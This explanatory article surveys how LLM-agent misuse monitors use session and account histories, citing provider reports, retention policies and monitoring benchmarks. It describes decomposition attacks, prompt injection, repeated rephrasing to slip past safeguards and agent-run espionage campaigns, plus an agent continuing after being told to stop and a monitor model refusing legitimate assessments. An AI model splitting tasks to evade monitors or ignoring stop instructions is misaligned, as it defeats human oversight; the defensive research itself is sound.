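# Session and account histories in the monitoring of LLM agents

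## What a monitor can remember, and why memory became an issue

Large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, produce text. Developers use them to build agents, which are programs that let a model act through other software, for instance by running code, searching the web or sending email. People can use agents to do harm, and agents sometimes take actions their users never asked for, so the companies that supply the models run monitors. A monitor is a separate system that reads an agent's traffic and can flag or block it.

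Some monitors evaluate each request on its own. Others keep state, meaning any information from earlier activity that they use to evaluate new activity, such as a full transcript, a running score, or a note that an account received a warning last week. These records help catch abusers, but they also cover everyone else's work. Providers, their customers and security researchers disagree about how much state a monitor should keep, whom it should cover, and who should hold it.

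### The agent loop and the monitor's place in it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs, and most agents work in much the same way. The agent program combines the user's message with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and one message from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls. A session is one continuous conversation or run, and its transcript is the full ordered record of messages, tool calls and results.

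Codex resends the conversation so far with every request, and OpenAI's servers need not store anything between requests. A stateless check, which uses only the current request and keeps nothing afterwards, may therefore still have access to most of the session. This no longer holds in long sessions, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter, partly encrypted substitute, and later requests no longer contain the early steps in readable form.

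The provider's monitor usually sits between the agent program and the model, where messages, tool calls and tool results all pass. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one such arrangement, in which several classifiers run during the conversation. Each is a Claude model prompted or trained to detect one type of violation. The classifiers can trigger extra instructions to the main model or stop its response. Staff can then warn the user or close the account, and Anthropic also runs slower analysis to find patterns that no single exchange shows. A monitor in this position has no access to work that the user does by hand or gives to another company's model.

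### Four levels of state

Suppose a firm sells fake hotel reviews and uses an agent to write them. In one request, the firm asks for a short review of the Harbour Hotel by a guest who enjoyed the breakfast. A monitor that sees only this request has no reason to object, because real guests ask for help with reviews every day.

A monitor with the session history can also see what the agent did earlier in the same run. The agent wrote five other reviews of the Harbour Hotel, each as a different guest, such as a retired teacher or a couple on honeymoon, and saved them all in a spreadsheet with a column of guests' names. That looks odd, though a hotel might want sample reviews to train its reception staff.

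A monitor with account-level state files each session under an identity key, such as an account number or an API key (the credential a customer's software uses to call the model). It finds that this account ran forty such sessions in three weeks, each about a different hotel. In several of them, the agent checked which reviews a travel site had taken down. This pattern makes staff training a much weaker explanation.

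The last level covers many accounts. The monitor can find that nine accounts, all opened in the same few days, praise the same forty hotels, and that three of them also write one-star reviews of the competitors next door. These sessions form a campaign, which is a set of sessions, perhaps from several accounts, that serve one harmful goal. If the firm had ordered only one review from each account, the lower levels would not have revealed the campaign.

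A monitor with wider state also picks up more innocent coincidences. For example, thirty hospitality students working on the same assignment about the same hotels would look much like the nine accounts.

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for an alarm tends to raise both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares activity across accounts. In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught 75% of campaigns, with a false-positive rate of 2.7%.

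Detection and false-positive rates depend on what is counted. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, and they count false positives per conversation. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request would produce at least one false alarm in about a quarter of harmless sessions of 300 requests, so it is not necessarily better than a rate of 2.7% per conversation.

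Misuse is also rare, so most of the sessions a monitor flags can be harmless. If a provider has a million sessions a day, a hundred of them harmful, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate per session would flag 80 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

### Other records of the same conversation

A monitor's record is easy to confuse with two other stores that may hold the same text. One is the agent's own memory: the notes, files and lessons it keeps between sessions so that it can resume its work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of this kind of memory, covers how retained material comes to authorise later actions, how it spreads between sessions and users, and how developers can repair it when it goes stale or wrong. This memory is meant to help with the task, and whoever runs the agent can usually edit it. A monitor's record is meant for judging conduct, and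 it loses much of its value if the person under review can rewrite it.

A monitor's records are separate from the application's store of conversations, which lets a user reopen last week's chat. In its developer documentation, OpenAI calls the monitor's records "abuse monitoring logs" and the stored conversations and similar data "application state". The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and by default OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days. It sets the retention period for application state separately. On its Assistants service, for example, the logs last 30 days, while application state stays until the customer deletes it. Some services can hold application state even for a customer with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. The amount of chat history a user sees on the screen is therefore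 poor evidence of whether a monitor keeps a history.

### Two forerunners

Computer security researchers took up the question of memory decades before LLMs. Dorothy Denning's 1987 model of intrusion detection kept a historical profile for each user. Software matched every new log entry with the right profile, updated the profile where necessary and reported departures from it. NIDES, a later system from the research institute SRI, built profiles of normal behaviour for individual users, groups, remote computers and the system as a whole. These are close to the account and many-account levels above. SRI designed the profiles to store as little history as possible while keeping enough to recognise an anomaly. Such profiles can't show whether a new user's behaviour is unusual for that user, because there is no history to compare it with, and account histories for LLMs have the same limitation.

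The other forerunner comes from machine learning. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker with no access to the classifier's internals can find one by sending many nearly identical images and watching the labels. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) pointed out that earlier defences had judged each image separately, although a company that hosts a classifier can remember what a user sent before.

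Their detector stored each user's recent queries for a limited time. It turned every image x into an embedding E(x), a list of numbers that places similar images close together, and computed the mean distance from the new query to its k nearest neighbours among the stored ones:

d(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖, summed over the k nearest stored queries xᵢ.

The detector flagged a query if d(x) fell below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order, and they warned that a working service might need an even lower rate. Storing embeddings took less space than storing whole images. They also noted the privacy risk of keeping users' queries longer than necessary.

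Chen and colleagues assumed that the provider would cancel an account on detection and that each new account would take the attacker some effort or expense, such as obtaining a valid phone number or credit card. They therefore measured the defence by how many accounts an attacker would have to open before succeeding. This measure is useful only to the extent that the second assumption holds. The threshold also limits the defence. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) formalises this limit by deriving upper bounds on the detection rate of such defences and analysing how that rate trades off against false positives.

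The image work established that a series of queries can reveal an attack when no single query does. It detected attacks by the similarity of their images, a test that carries over only partly to LLM agents. When someone divides a harmful task into pieces, which researchers call decomposition, the pieces may look quite unlike each other, and each may look like thousands of honest requests.

### The cases of 2025 and 2026

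By August 2025 Anthropic was already summarising individual interactions and searching the summaries for account-level problems. The case that researchers now cite most often when arguing for memory came a month later. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in mid-September the company detected an operation against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and published its findings on 13 November 2025.

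The traffic consisted of technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", but it looked different as a whole. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than any human operator could have sustained, and far more data went into the model than text came out.

Accounts of the discovery differ slightly. Anthropic wrote that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", while Brown and colleagues describe the company as stitching together evidence from separate agent sessions. Both may be right, but they point to different kinds of memory. Sustained activity can show up in one account's history, or even in a count of requests, whereas linking sessions requires a monitor or an investigator to compare them. Anthropic did not specify which record led to the first alarm, so the case supports keeping more than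 the single request but does not show how much more. Detection also came late, after the operators had got their campaign under way. Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers for cyber misuse, prototyping earlier detection of autonomous attacks and developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations.

The next case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) covered its release on 10 September. Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, ran an espionage operation against roughly fifty organisations, including schools, retailers, energy companies and government agencies. Anthropic gives no separate date for detecting the operation. It observed a team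 running several lines of work in parallel on shared tools and infrastructure, with target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions saved from one working session to the next. The company banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

The operators' agents resumed each session with the history of the whole campaign, while a stateless check would have started each time with no history. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* cites this operation to explain why Anthropic added monitoring across requests for customers who do not let it retain their data.

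A few days before the report came out, Anthropic had argued more generally, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (1 September 2026), that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it at once is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. By then it had introduced 30-day data retention, starting with its model Fable 5, and many customers in regulated industries had found this hard to accept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as similarly finding that risks often emerge over time and not in one prompt and its response.

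These are providers' descriptions of their own traffic, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. The descriptions show that campaigns spread over many sessions occur and do damage, but they don't show how common such campaigns are or how many a good stateless check would have stopped at an early step.

### Five views

Some customers and developers want a monitor to judge each request as it arrives and keep nothing, so that there is no record to leak. Others would keep a record for one session, so that the monitor can judge each step in light of earlier ones. Supporters of account histories want to keep summaries, scores or past warnings about a customer from one session to the next. Brown and colleagues, among others, argue that a monitor should compare many accounts, because a campaign may leave too little evidence in any single one. Anthropic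 and OpenAI have also begun to offer an arrangement in which the customer stores the record under its own encryption keys and the provider runs automated checks on it.

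## Checking each request and keeping nothing

The first argument for stateless checks is that keeping records is risky. A thief can steal a stored prompt, a court can demand it, and an investigator can misunderstand it a year later. A provider that checks a request, answers it and deletes it avoids most of these risks.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* takes this view furthest. It describes the servers that handle requests too demanding for the AI model on an iPhone. Apple's first requirement is "stateless computation", meaning that the servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, even for debugging. Its engineers warn that ordinary maintenance can leak data, such as when a software update adds routine logging that captures users' text by mistake, or when an administrator copies users' data while backing up a server during an outage. Criminals also try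 to steal administrators' credentials to reach this data. Outsiders usually can't verify a promise not to log, so Apple left out general-purpose logging and remote administrator access and committed to publishing the software for researchers to inspect.

Apple also strips the sender's identity from each request, so the servers have no identity by which to group requests into a history. The company extended the system to Google's data centres in June 2026, and Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists stateless computation among the principles that stayed the same. But Apple built the system for a personal assistant, and a provider whose agents can break into company networks has more reason to review past requests.

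The legal risk became concrete in May 2025, when a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). The court was hearing a copyright case over the use of New York Times articles. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) told customers with zero data retention (ZDR) that the order did not affect them, because the company had never stored their prompts or responses. OpenAI's ongoing obligation to preserve logs ended that September, but in October it still held some users' data from April to September. The digital-rights group EFF also warns about "reverse" warrants, in which police typically give a company a place or a search term and ask for everyone who matches.

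Stored conversations are also easy to misread. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* describes them as unusually intimate and hard to interpret, and notes that companies publish almost nothing about how often their classifiers misjudge them. A novelist's questions about poisons look worse to someone who doesn't know about the novel. A stateless check can make the same mistake, but the novelist is usually just refused one answer.

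Some customers can't or won't buy a service that keeps records. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) allowed customers to process protected health information through its API only if their accounts had ZDR or a related arrangement called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, by contrast, describes an arrangement under the same US health privacy law, HIPAA, that permits storage with encryption, access controls and audit logs and doesn't also require ZDR. The law therefore allows some records, and part of the demand for ZDR comes from companies' own caution and their promises to clients. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that a large US utility cancelled a planned test of Anthropic's model Fable because Anthropic would not agree to irrevocable ZDR.

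A stateless check is also simple to build. It needs no database of histories and no rule for deciding whose history a request belongs to. Any server can run it on any request without waiting for a lookup.

### What one request reveals about its session

Other programs also resend the conversation with every request, as Codex does. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to have the client (the customer's program) do this, and OpenAI documents the same method for programs that use its API.

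When the agent of the firm that sells fake hotel reviews asks the model for a sixth review of the Harbour Hotel, the request also contains the first five, supposedly by the retired teacher, the couple on honeymoon and others, and the command that saved them in a spreadsheet. A monitor that reads this request and then discards it therefore has much the same evidence as one that stored the session.

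Both companies also offer to store the conversation, so the client sends only what is new. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation and deletes it within an hour of its last use. The client can't quietly change the provider's copy, but that copy is also a stored record. Anthropic's feature and OpenAI's stored conversations are ineligible for ZDR.

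When the client resends the conversation, it also decides what to send. Anthropic allows developers to include assistant messages that Claude never wrote, and many developers trim old material to save money. A provider that keeps no records has no earlier copy for comparison, so it checks the conversation as the client presents it.

Compaction, the shortening of long histories that Codex also uses, removes detail even if the client is honest. One of OpenAI's code examples sets the compaction threshold at 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 English words). *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a version of the instructions under which the user's messages are kept word for word, while the model's replies, tool calls and tool results go into a single encrypted item. In an agent session, where three lines from the user may lead to hundreds of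 actions, this makes most of the history unreadable.

Separate sessions share no context. If the firm starts a new session for each review, every request arrives without the other five guests' reviews, and a stateless check again has only one pleasant paragraph about breakfast to judge.

### What zero data retention covers

OpenAI's developer documentation describes how ZDR affects abuse monitoring logs and application state. By default, the logs cover all API use. OpenAI can keep them beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

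Customers can apply for either of two arrangements that keep their prompts and responses out of OpenAI's abuse logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring changes nothing else on the platform, so a customer may still have a month of responses stored on OpenAI's servers as application state. ZDR also switches off the storage of responses on OpenAI's two main text services, Responses and Chat Completions, even if the customer's software is set to store them.

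ZDR does not cover every service. The table lists OpenAI's default retention periods for some services and which of them a customer can use under ZDR.

| OpenAI service | Abuse monitoring logs | Application state | Eligible for ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 30 days | 30 days | Yes |
| Chat Completions | 30 days | None, with exceptions | Yes |
| Embeddings | 30 days | None | Yes |
| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
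| Agents | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Files | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Batches | 30 days | Until deleted | No |

A company could therefore sign a ZDR agreement, upload its contracts through the Files service and leave them there for years.

Even the eligible services keep some data briefly. When several requests begin with the same text, OpenAI may store an encrypted copy of the model's intermediate calculations for that text for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating them. If a request runs in the background, its response stays on disk for about ten minutes.

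Images are an exception for a different reason. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, as its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains. The company scans image and file inputs for this material when they arrive. If the classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, whatever retention arrangement the customer has.

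OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a customer for specific models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag on those models and have staff read it.

Other providers have different retention rules. Under Anthropic's older form of ZDR, now called Legacy ZDR, the company may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session. This weakens the argument about misreading, because the conversations most likely to be kept are those a classifier found suspicious. Under Google's version, retention depends on which features a customer turns on. Business Standard reports that Google can store prompts and outputs for 30 days when answers are based on Google Maps.

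ZDR, which concerns how long a provider keeps a text, is also easy to confuse with a promise not to use the text to train later models. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API customers' data unless they opt in. An ordinary customer's prompts can therefore stay in the logs for 30 days, subject to court orders, without being used for training. Signing up for ZDR removes the logs but doesn't change the training policy, which already covers every API customer.

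Under ZDR, a provider can still keep some data about the customer. The arrangement covers customer content, which OpenAI defines to exclude account details, billing information and usage statistics. A monitor that keeps no prompts could therefore still detect that an account sent ten thousand requests overnight.

### Misuse that shows only in aggregate

The main objection to checking requests one at a time, raised by both Anthropic and OpenAI, is that some misuse shows only across several interactions. In August 2026, OpenAI's safety systems for ZDR customers still evaluated each interaction individually. Axios quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Many security staff ask each of these questions for good reasons.

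Another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that keeps working after the user tells it to stop, is easier to catch with a stateless check. The resent conversation normally includes the instruction to stop, so one request can contain both the instruction and the work that followed, at least until the client trims or compacts the conversation.

Anthropic gives the example of a person who sends hundreds of slightly different prompts until one gets past the safeguards. If a check stops 99% of such prompts and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real errors are not independent, because a check that catches one version will probably catch its near-copies, so the true probability may be much lower. But a stateless check treats every attempt like the first, so it can't step in because of repeated attempts, as a monitor with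 a memory could have done after the twentieth.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much misuse goes undetected in practice. Microsoft warns Azure OpenAI customers that detection "may be less accurate" when they opt out of standard monitoring and nobody reviews the content, but it gives no figure. In a simulation by Brown and colleagues, a monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught somewhat fewer campaigns than one that compared accounts, which suggests a real but moderate loss. The loss would probably be larger for a check that receives only part of each conversation.

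Defenders of stateless checks reply that the monitor is not the only safeguard. The model can refuse a harmful request without any record of earlier ones. When Claude refuses, Anthropic's API returns the policy category the request fell under, so a customer can count refusals for each of its users and follow up on someone who has thirty in an afternoon.

OpenAI relies on customers for this kind of work. A company with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring accepts responsibility for its users' conduct, and it can use its own logs to investigate alerts and share what it finds. This works well when the culprit is one employee or end user of an honest company. It fails if the customer itself misuses the model or never looks at its logs, and no customer can find a campaign that runs through several other companies' accounts.

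Providers can also limit which customers get ZDR, and for which models. OpenAI approves each customer in advance, so opening an account with a credit card is not enough. Anthropic does not normally offer Legacy ZDR for its Fable and Mythos models, which require 30 days of retention, but in November 2026 it began letting business customers hold that record themselves, Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI is adding checks across related interactions, called Private Safety Processing, so it can keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models. Both companies still sell arrangements in which they store no prompts, but they no longer consider checking each request sufficient for their most capable models.

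## Keeping a record of one session

A session usually contains a whole task: what the user asked for, what the agent did and what its tools returned. This is the main reason for making the session the unit of memory. A monitor can compare each step with the instructions and the earlier steps without a user profile or even the user's name. The provider can delete the record once the task is over.

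The user's instructions matter as much as the agent's earlier steps, because an agent that deletes forty files may be wrecking a project or doing exactly what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of a monitor for the company's coding agent. A version that read only the agent's tool calls let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore gives the monitor the user's messages as well.

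### View, cadence and score

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a session monitor by its view, cadence and scoring function. The view is the part of the transcript that the monitor reads, which may be only the latest message or everything so far. The cadence is when the monitor judges the session, such as after every message or only after the agent's own messages. The scoring function assigns the view a number for how suspicious it looks. The monitor flags the session the first time this score reaches a threshold.

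For the agent that writes fake hotel reviews, the view determines whether the monitor scores a review as a single pleasant paragraph or as the sixth about the same hotel. The cadence limits how soon the monitor can react, and one that runs only at the end of the session can't stop any of the reviews.

Many agents resend the conversation with every request, so a monitor doesn't always need to store a record to see the full session. But a running score isn't part of the conversation, so the monitor has to store it. Most experiments on session monitors measure the value of reading the history, regardless of who stores it.

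### Adding up weak signals

A running score lets several mildly suspicious steps count together. The usual method is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in manufacturing:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with S_0 = 0.

Here x_t is the suspicion score of step t, and k is an allowance for the suspicion that ordinary work produces. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold. The following example uses invented numbers, with k = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6.

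| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x_t | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| x_t − k | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Running sum S_t | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The alarm comes at step five. A monitor that scored each step separately, with an alarm threshold of 0.7, would not have raised one, because no step scores above 0.4.

An average would work less well than the running sum. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which proposes a formula for scoring conversations, argues that more evidence should always produce a higher score. Suppose ten harmless steps, each with a score of 0.1, come before the five in the table. The average over all fifteen is only 0.17, but the running sum still ends at 0.65 because it stays at zero through the harmless steps. Without the floor at zero, those steps would have lowered the sum to −1.0 and masked the later rise. If a session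 returns to ordinary work before the alarm, the sum falls back towards zero.

*SafeDream* (2026) applies the rule to conversations in which someone tries to talk a model out of its safety training over several turns. It first converts each risk estimate r to log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), and sets k to the average for harmless conversations. When the sum is just below the threshold, the system runs a further analysis. *SafeDream* cites a proof that CUSUM gives the shortest detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known, but conversations meet neither condition.

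The rule also depends on the scores that go into it. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested it on agent runs, with k set to the median score of harmless steps. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On nine harmful runs and forty harmless ones, the AUC was 0.858 for the running sum and 0.766 for individual steps. But these attacks were concentrated in a few steps, and taking the highest score in each run did about as well, at 0.828.

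Corll then tried weaker signals spread over a whole run. Adding up the step scores helped on one type of task, though only four harmful runs were left to analyse. It failed on a broader set of tasks because the underlying detector gave harmful and harmless steps similar scores, leaving little signal to amplify.

### From the first tests to a common benchmark

The alternative is to ask an LLM to judge the history. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested off-the-shelf models in this role. The researchers wrote 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, disinformation and harassment, and divided them into subtasks that looked harmless. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about 50% of the harmful tasks when given them whole and about 10% when given them in pieces, so a model's own refusals are a poor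 substitute for a monitor that sees the history. The monitors correctly judged whether the intent was malicious in up to 86% of cases. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless subtasks, and more capable models were not necessarily better monitors.

In June 2025, Yueh-Han Chen, Joshi and colleagues (not the Chen of the image detector) published a sequential monitor designed for this problem. As each user request arrives, the monitor reads it together with all the earlier ones and estimates the probability that the whole series serves a harmful goal. They found that it still performed well on cheap models, as Pramod and colleagues report. But their test credited any flag at or before the decisive request, so flagging a harmful session at its first message earned full marks.

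Pramod and colleagues tried to fix this in their October 2026 benchmark, which has about 6,200 transcripts and covers two kinds of misuse, decomposition and prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it. The harmless transcripts for comparison include some in which the agent reads a hidden instruction and ignores it.

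Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message example, the agent drafts a phishing email early on, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so the window is messages 25 to 68. A first flag at message 1 gets no credit because nothing harmful has happened yet, and one at message 71 gets none because the agent has already sent the passwords.

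The team tested 17 monitor configurations. The table gives results for four of them, all running on Google's open model Gemma 4. Timing is the share of harmful sessions whose first flag fell inside the window. For both recall and timing, the table shows the best value each monitor achieved while flagging at most 10% of harmless sessions.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | Timing | Injection: AUC | Recall | Timing |
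|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message | Agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Full history | Intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Full history | Agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotes picked from the full history | Agent's suspiciousness | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

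Comparing the two monitors that rate the agent's latest action isolates the effect of history. On decomposition, the monitor given only the latest message missed about 22% of harmful sessions, and the one given the full history missed about 6%. The full history raised AUC by 0.02 to 0.07 on all nine models that ran both versions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, recall was already 90.0% with only the latest message and rose to 96.1% with the full history, so a good model may make up for some of the missing history. The agents in these transcripts also tend to state what they are about to do, which probably makes a single message more informative than it would be in real traffic.

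Performance also depends on what the monitor is asked to rate. When asked about the intent of the whole conversation, a monitor with full history did slightly better on decomposition but no better than chance on injection. Every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction, even when the agent ignores it, so a monitor that rates content flags all of them. This monitor's false-positive rate never fell below 63%. Yueh-Han Chen's prompts, which also rate content, had the same problem, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.59.

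When Pramod and colleagues inserted unrelated harmless requests between the harmful ones, recall with Gemma fell by one to five percentage points, a smaller effect than in the 2025 workshop study.

Allowing false alarms on 10% of harmless sessions is generous for a service where nearly all sessions are harmless. The team chose 10% because it was the loosest common limit at which most of the monitors had a usable threshold. At 2%, the three main monitors on Gemma had a usable threshold in only one of six cases (three monitors on two kinds of misuse), because they gave the maximum score to too many harmless sessions.

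### Flags that come too early

On decomposition, even the best monitor on Gemma placed its first flag inside the harm window in about half of the harmful sessions. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for someone's credentials. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, where the label came a little late, and one was a plain mistake. A human reviewer might welcome most of these flags, but they are a bigger problem if the monitor blocks automatically, because it would stop work that might still turn out to be innocent.

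The table suggests that history improves timing, but the researchers picked the best threshold for it after seeing the results. When they fixed the threshold beforehand on a separate set of harmless sessions, the result depended on the model. On Gemma, the action-rating monitor placed its first flag inside the window in 21.4% of harmful sessions with full history and 33.4% with only the latest message. On Alibaba's Qwen3.6, the figures were 39.5% and 36.4%. History clearly helps a monitor notice that a session is harmful, but it is uncertain whether it helps the monitor find the right moment.

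Refusals caused another difficulty. The team copied harmful transcripts up to the first harmful step and had the agent refuse at that point. On most models, monitors that rate actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions, always before the refusal. The monitor that rates intent usually scored the refusal message between 8 and 9.3 out of 10, apparently because a message that names the suspected fraud looks like confirmation of it. Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as errors, since the agent did no harm. A provider looking for abusive users might disagree, because someone did ask the agent to do something harmful.

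All of this evidence is synthetic. One Gemma model wrote the agent's side of every transcript and invented the tool results, and LLMs labelled where the harm window starts for decomposition. When a second model relabelled 40 transcripts, it chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them.

### Long sessions and the ledger

The benchmark's sessions are also short. In the main decomposition set, the text Gemma wrote averages about 1,400 tokens per transcript, while a real coding session can run to hundreds of thousands. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to a monitor as the record grows.

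They started with transcripts in which an agent reads a user's emails and repays the user's debts to friends. They padded these with harmless email and file searches, sometimes to more than 50,000 tokens, and inserted violations, such as paying the wrong person or spending from a forbidden budget. Each harmful transcript had a nearly identical harmless partner. The monitor rated suspicion from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the suspicion gap, which is the mean score of the harmful transcripts minus that of the harmless ones.

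Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the whole transcript, separated harmful from harmless transcripts reasonably well in short sessions, but above 50,000 tokens the gap between them was close to zero. Yang and colleagues attribute this to paranoia, meaning that a model that loses track of the details tends to rate everything as suspicious. In some long sessions, monitors rated the harmless transcripts higher than the harmful ones.

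The proposed remedy is a ledger. One model reads the whole transcript and writes a neutral list of the relevant facts, such as whom the user wanted to pay and who received the money. A second model reads only this list and gives the score. In sessions above 50,000 tokens, the ledger raised Sonnet 4.5's gap to more than 1.5 points for most types of violation. It also avoided a failure in Claude Haiku 4.5, which had refused to assess 80% to 100% of the transcripts in which an agent might have split one large payment into several small ones. The model often treated the question as a request for help with money laundering.

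The comparison is biased towards the ledger, though, because the researchers wrote a separate fact-finding prompt for each of the four types of violation, while the ordinary monitor received only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from knowing what to look for. In some cases of divided payments, the list's neutral wording also gave so little sign of anything wrong that the second model's suspicion scores came out lower. The weakest of the seven Claude models tested gained little on the harder violations.

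The monitor that Pramod and colleagues built from extracted quotes is a more general version of the same idea, with a single prompt for every kind of harm. On Gemma it matched the full-history monitor that rates actions, but on Qwen3.6 its AUC on decomposition was lower, at 0.919 against 0.962. Writing notes first therefore brings no consistent benefit in short sessions. The evidence that it helps in long ones comes mainly from one artificial banking task and from models that Anthropic has since replaced. A provider could also store only the ledger and delete the transcript.

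### Tracking the model's internal state

Whoever runs the model can monitor more than text. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the conversation so far, known as its internal representation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, track how these numbers move during a session. Their system, DART, works with a direction u, which it learns by comparing harmful runs with harmless ones. When a new piece of context arrives, such as a user message or a tool result, the representation changes from h_i to h_(i+1). DART measures how far it moved along u and adds up the movements:

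A_t = Σ (h_(i+1) − h_i) · u = (h_(t+1) − h_0) · u, summed over i from 0 to t.

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the representation started and where it is now. DART flags the session when A_t passes a threshold.

This sum has no allowance k and no floor at zero, so small movements from ordinary work add up. On ASEval, a benchmark in which only about a quarter of the pieces in a harmful run carry a malicious instruction, the first version of the monitor caught between 7% and 40% of attacks, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues then adjusted u so that harmless steps average zero along it, and removed the main directions in which ordinary tool use varies. These changes raised the catch rate to between 60% and 85%, with no false alarms on any of the six models. On MT-AgentRisk, where every turn advances the harm, DART caught all the attacks and flagged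 an average of 12% of harmless runs, with rates from zero to 28% across models.

When DART detects a problem, it adds a reminder to the conversation, quoting the most suspicious piece and telling the agent not to carry it out. The share of attacks that the agent did not refuse fell from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. Since DART had detected every attack on MT-AgentRisk, the remaining 25% are attacks that the agent did not refuse despite the reminder.

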